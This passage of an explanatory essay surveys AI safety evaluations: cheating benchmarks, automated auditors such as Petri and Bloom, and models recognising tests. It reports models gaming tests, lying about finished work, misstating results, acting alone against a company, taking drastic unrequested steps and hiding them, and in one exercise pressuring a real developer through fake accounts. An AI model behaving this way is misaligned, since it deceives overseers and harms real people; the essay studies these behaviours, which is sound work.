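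Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more. Their evidence is limited, because it comes from only eight models, seven of them from two companies. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were also exceptions, cheating less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Instructions affected cheating rates more than the choice of model did. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, while the strictest told them to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting a model flag the problem for a person and quit lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

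The loosest prompt gives a model two conflicting orders, so the 92% partly measures which one GPT-5 put first. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of impossible tasks in general. They repeated a chess experiment in which models could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt asked models to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. When they changed one sentence to ask about chess ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero.

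ImpossibleBench also contains broken tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. If GPT-5 passed none of the broken conflicting tasks, its pass rate on the sound ones would be about 67%, compared with 54% on all 348. But if it passed some of them by repairing the test file, the benchmark counted ordinary maintenance as cheating.

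### Newer models

Which models cheat varies across more recent tests, but in most of them some leading models cheat very often. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small impossible tasks and ran each model 120 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Kimi K3 cheated in 69%, but it usually explained the conflict clearly in its report, which Gemini never did.

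CheatBench gives models tasks that are hard to do honestly but not obviously impossible. Each task includes a clue that leads to the answer, such as a file path in a photograph's metadata, and following the clue counts as cheating. Across ten categories of work, the average cheating rate ranged from 11% for Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

Phan and colleagues also report that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than newer ones on matched examples from four kinds of task. The older models found fewer of the clues and followed fewer of those they found. Most of this apparent inverse scaling seems to come from Google's models. Averaged over all runs on those four tasks, the cheating rate was about 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with about 56% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 61% for its newer model, Astra. On creative writing, GPT-5 cheated much more than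 Astra, 95% against 35%.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest shortcut rate of seven models, at 76%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 21%. A newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, has the lowest rate on CheatBench, so a company's later models aren't necessarily worse.

The evidence on false answers, which TruthfulQA tests for, is similarly mixed. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' set of 6,000 expert questions, GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, against 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined. It can rise even as false answers become rarer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%. One that answers 40 correctly,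 declines 30 and gets 30 wrong has a rate of 50%, but gives three times as many false answers.

Evaluators also have to catch the cheating, which is harder on complex work. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how this kind of oversight could get worse as models improve. In one of AISI's own security evaluations, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

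### Checking a safety test against general ability

To find out whether a safety test really rises or falls with capability, evaluators need to compare many models at once. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, propose a way to do this:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary ability tests and put the tests on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of those scores that varies most between models (the first principal component). This is each model's capability score.
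3. Score the safety test so that higher means safer, and calculate the rank correlation between the two.

The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' results on 12 ability tests. If a safety test correlates highly with this score, it mostly measures general ability, so a company could present an ordinary bigger model as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test, which is inverse scaling.

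MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test how well models satisfy people's preferences, turned out to measure mostly ability. Their correlations with ability were 0.79 and 0.62, compared with an average correlation of 0.68 among ability tests.

A single correlation can miss a reversal. For the five invented models in the earlier example, the rank correlation between ability and correct answers is 0.6, which suggests that the test tracks ability fairly well. For the first three alone, it is −1, meaning that the more able models gave fewer correct answers. The correlation also depends on which companies' models are in the sample. Opus 5.5 leads HLE-Diamond and has the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench. If a few such models dominate the sample, the correlation will suggest that stronger models cheat less, even if cheating gets worse from one version to the next at other companies. Apollo Research,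 which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Fault or symptom

None of these inverse trends has clearly held across companies and model generations. On several of the prize's tasks, the trend reversed through scale alone. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens both before and after training on human feedback, so the feedback training can't explain its success. On Resisting Correction, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made the problem worse. For tasks like these, larger models seem to have acquired the missing skill.

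Cheating looks different, because the models usually have the skill to behave well. In 97% of the cheating runs that Ozer and Nti examined, the model had recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the description. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the description takes priority and that the model should leave the bad test failing, cheating stopped in all 280 runs, including those of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Reminders were less reliable on CheatBench. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut Astra's average cheating rate from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%.

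A model's own statements are also a poor guide to its behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about cutting corners, some with high stakes for the model, but it cheated in most of its coding runs.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 coding tasks and concluded that the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models was resolved. Yet Claude Opus 5 cheated in about 49% of CheatBench's tasks on average. Even Opus 5.5, which never cheated in five of CheatBench's categories, opened a planted proof in 62% of the mathematics runs. Results also don't carry over reliably between similar coding tests. On ImpossibleBench's own LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 had a perfect record on Ozer and Nti's tasks, so whatever Anthropic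 changed in training suppressed cheating on one set of impossible coding tasks without eliminating it on another.

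## Petri: models that test the behaviour of other models

People designed the traps in ImpossibleBench and CheatBench, and each trap catches one kind of misconduct. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know whether it would deceive or flatter users, help with crimes, or resist being switched off. Checking for all of these takes far more test situations than people have time to write. Anthropic notes that written tests also go out of date, either because they leak into training data or because models become too capable for them.

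Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to test another. As with MathDuels, the hope is that the tests will keep up with the target models because the testing models improve too. But a safety test measures how a model chooses to behave, so a target that recognises the test can pass by behaving well only during the test.

### From written questions to staged situations

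In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had language models write the tests. For many traits, such as a desire for power, one model wrote statements that someone with the trait would or wouldn't agree with, and another model filtered out the poor ones. The method produced 154 datasets, and crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. It also revealed new cases of inverse scaling. For example, larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them.

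Such questions reveal what a model says about itself, which can differ from what it does, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Petri therefore puts the target in a situation where it has to act:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of the situation or behaviour to explore.
2. An auditor model reads the seed, makes a plan, and sets the scene by writing the target's instructions and inventing tools for it to use.
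3. The auditor plays everyone the target talks to and makes up the results of its tool calls. If the target searches a company's email, the auditor writes the emails. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and flattery, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, just below GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the highest, at over 0.4. The absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds invite bad behaviour.

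One group of seeds gave the target a routine job at a fictional company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. Several models tried to expose the company on their own initiative. Anthropic then changed one feature of the situation at a time. Models tried to expose the company much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, and somewhat less often when its leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, so they may have been following a familiar plot more than weighing the harm.

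Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which came out in January with 181 seeds. Each target went through every seed twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored all 362 transcripts for each target, which limits the effect of any judge's bias towards its own company's models. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most qualities, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

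In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that no AI developer would control it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The third version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. It also includes Bloom, a tool for measuring one behaviour in depth.

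### Bloom: a test suite from one description

Petri suits a researcher who doesn't yet know what a model might do wrong. Once researchers have found a behaviour, they usually want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a description of the behaviour and, if available, a few example transcripts. One model works out what the behaviour looks like and why it matters. A model then writes many different scenarios that might bring it out, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the target. In each scenario, a model plays the user and the tools until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10.

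The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to build suites for four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging users' delusions. They ran the suites on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

The researchers checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best two of 11 judges. With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. Both judges had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made. Agreement with the human scores was best at the two ends of the scale, where it matters most for a measure that counts only high scores.

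In another check, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to adopt ten unusual habits, hid those instructions from the tester and judge, and compared the models with normal ones. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the normal ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did just as much.

The results depend a lot on which model does the testing. In one test, the altered model had a habit of becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and normal models' scores differed by about one point out of ten, compared with about six for the other testers. Yet GPT-5 was better at simulating complicated technical settings. Changing how long the tester reasoned also reordered three of the four Claude models in a test of whether models favour themselves. A newer or generally stronger model isn't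 automatically a better tester, just as the best solvers in MathDuels weren't always the best at writing problems.

### Whether models notice

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may mention the test in its answer or written reasoning, or it may recognize the test without mentioning it. Counting mentions is easy but misses the second kind of case. Researchers often look for those cases by training a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones.

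*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It reported that awareness rises smoothly with size, but it excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because their pattern was anomalous. A reply, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), compared models within families, including Qwen, and found no simple rise that held for every family. In two families, the layer where a probe worked best moved from late in the network to early as models got larger. If a study measured awareness at only one layer, this shift could look like a change in awareness.

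In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe at the best layer separated tests from real use in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The distinction is therefore present in the models' activity, but a model may not use it when deciding what to do. A probe can also pick up differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

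The trend across generations is clearer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, the company says the model often recognised tests and didn't always mention it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

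Anthropic's November system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) uses a more demanding measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test seems to have affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached this level for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

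Cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. As a rough calculation, suppose awareness prevented all misconduct in those 43% of transcripts, and that they would otherwise have had the same rate of misconduct as the rest. The true rate would then be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured rate. It could be even higher, because the situations most likely to produce misconduct are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests.

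Some evaluators have given up on individual tests for this reason. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

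### Better behaviour, or worse

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in Petri's first results, often speculated that it was being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which brought its behaviour closer to that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. This is fairly good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on noticing the test, although suppressing features can have side effects.

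A simpler experiment gave a similar result for one of the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the sentence and 53% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated more, but an evaluator who told it about the benchmark would still have measured its cheating rate almost correctly. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

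Peralice also found that a model's explanations can mislead whoever grades its runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable had misstated the numbers in its own code, but its explanations sounded honest, so when peralice first skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. A judge that takes such an explanation at face value will pass the model, however good the auditor's scenario was.

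Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false one lowered it. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real work also misstated the test's purpose most often.

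Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, according to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*. In one case, it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. So a test can overstate a model's faults as well as hide them, depending on what the model thinks the evaluator wants.

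A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes that nothing is real. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

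In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it suspects a simulation. That seems right, since a model that makes this excuse in a test can also make it in real use.

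### Making tests more like real use

One response is to remove clues that the target is being tested. Anthropic distinguishes clues that come from a poorly written test, such as a user who talks oddly, from those that belong to the scenario. For example, a test of whether a model abuses power has to give it power, which is suspicious. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added concrete names and background to the seeds and had a classifier check each of the auditor's messages. The auditor had to rewrite any message that looked implausible before the target saw it. Together, these changes reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. Anthropic expected awareness that models don't mention to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

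With the added realism, the chance to misbehave came later and among more ordinary material, so some target models missed it. A model that never opens the incriminating email gets a good score without ever deciding whether to misbehave.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on of the same name that replaces much of the simulated setup. It runs the target model inside software that people use it with, such as a coding assistant, with the software's real instructions and tools. The auditor still writes what happens there, so its mistakes can reveal that the target is being tested.

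OpenAI goes further with a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them before its release. OpenAI uses this to predict how often the model will misbehave. The real openings contain none of the mistakes an auditor can make, but people rarely put a model in charge of anything valuable. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including it, whereas a Petri seed can set up the rare situation directly. Real conversations are also private, so outside evaluators usually can't run the check themselves, which makes it less convincing to everyone but the developer.

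### Better auditors against better targets

Suppose a model has a flaw that would show in real use. An audit will find it only if the auditor creates a situation that would bring the flaw out, and the target doesn't then behave well because it recognises a test. The chance of finding the flaw is therefore:

chance of finding it = chance the situation would bring it out × (1 − chance the target recognises the test and behaves well)

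The table uses invented figures for four generations in which auditors and targets both improve. The last column assumes that half of all models have the flaw and that models without it always pass.

| Generation | Situation would bring out the flaw | Target recognises the test and behaves well | Audit finds the flaw | Chance that a model which passes has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 45% | 35% |
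| 2 | 70% | 30% | 49% | 34% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 10% | 47% |

In the second generation, the better auditor makes the test slightly harder for a flawed model to pass. By the fourth generation, the auditor's situations are almost perfect, yet a flawed model passes 90% of the time. The model had a 50% chance of being flawed before the test, and a pass hardly changes that estimate.

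Better auditors could also write more convincing scenes, which would lower the third column. But the target needs only one mistake to recognise that a scene is staged. If each of 40 messages has a 2% chance of containing an obvious slip, 55% of conversations will contain at least one. Halving the rate of slips lowers this to 33%. The auditor's ability to rewind helps, and so does checking messages before sending them.

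Using many seeds also helps, if they differ enough. A target that recognises 90% of 181 unrelated situations as tests will still take about 18 for real. Variants of one story give much less protection, because a target that recognises one will probably recognise the others. Anthropic had this worry about the Haiku 4.5 scenarios, which were many versions of three stories.

A weak auditor does badly against a more capable target. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* that automated attackers succeed much less often once the target is more capable than they are. Developers can avoid this capability gap by using their newest model as the auditor, but outside evaluators can't until they have access to it.

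The evidence from 2026 suggests that targets have the advantage over auditors, at least among Claude models. The share of audit transcripts in which a model's awareness of being tested affected its choices rose to 43%, and Fable 5.2's behaviour on peralice's task changed far more than its predecessor's when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Petri's scores don't show the test getting harder either. In January, newer models did better with the same seeds and auditors, as they would on any fixed test. Neither the Petri nor the Bloom results compare successive generations of auditors on the same old target, which would be needed to find out whether better auditors make the test harder.

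It is also unclear how much newer models' behaviour has really improved. After the hacking incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.
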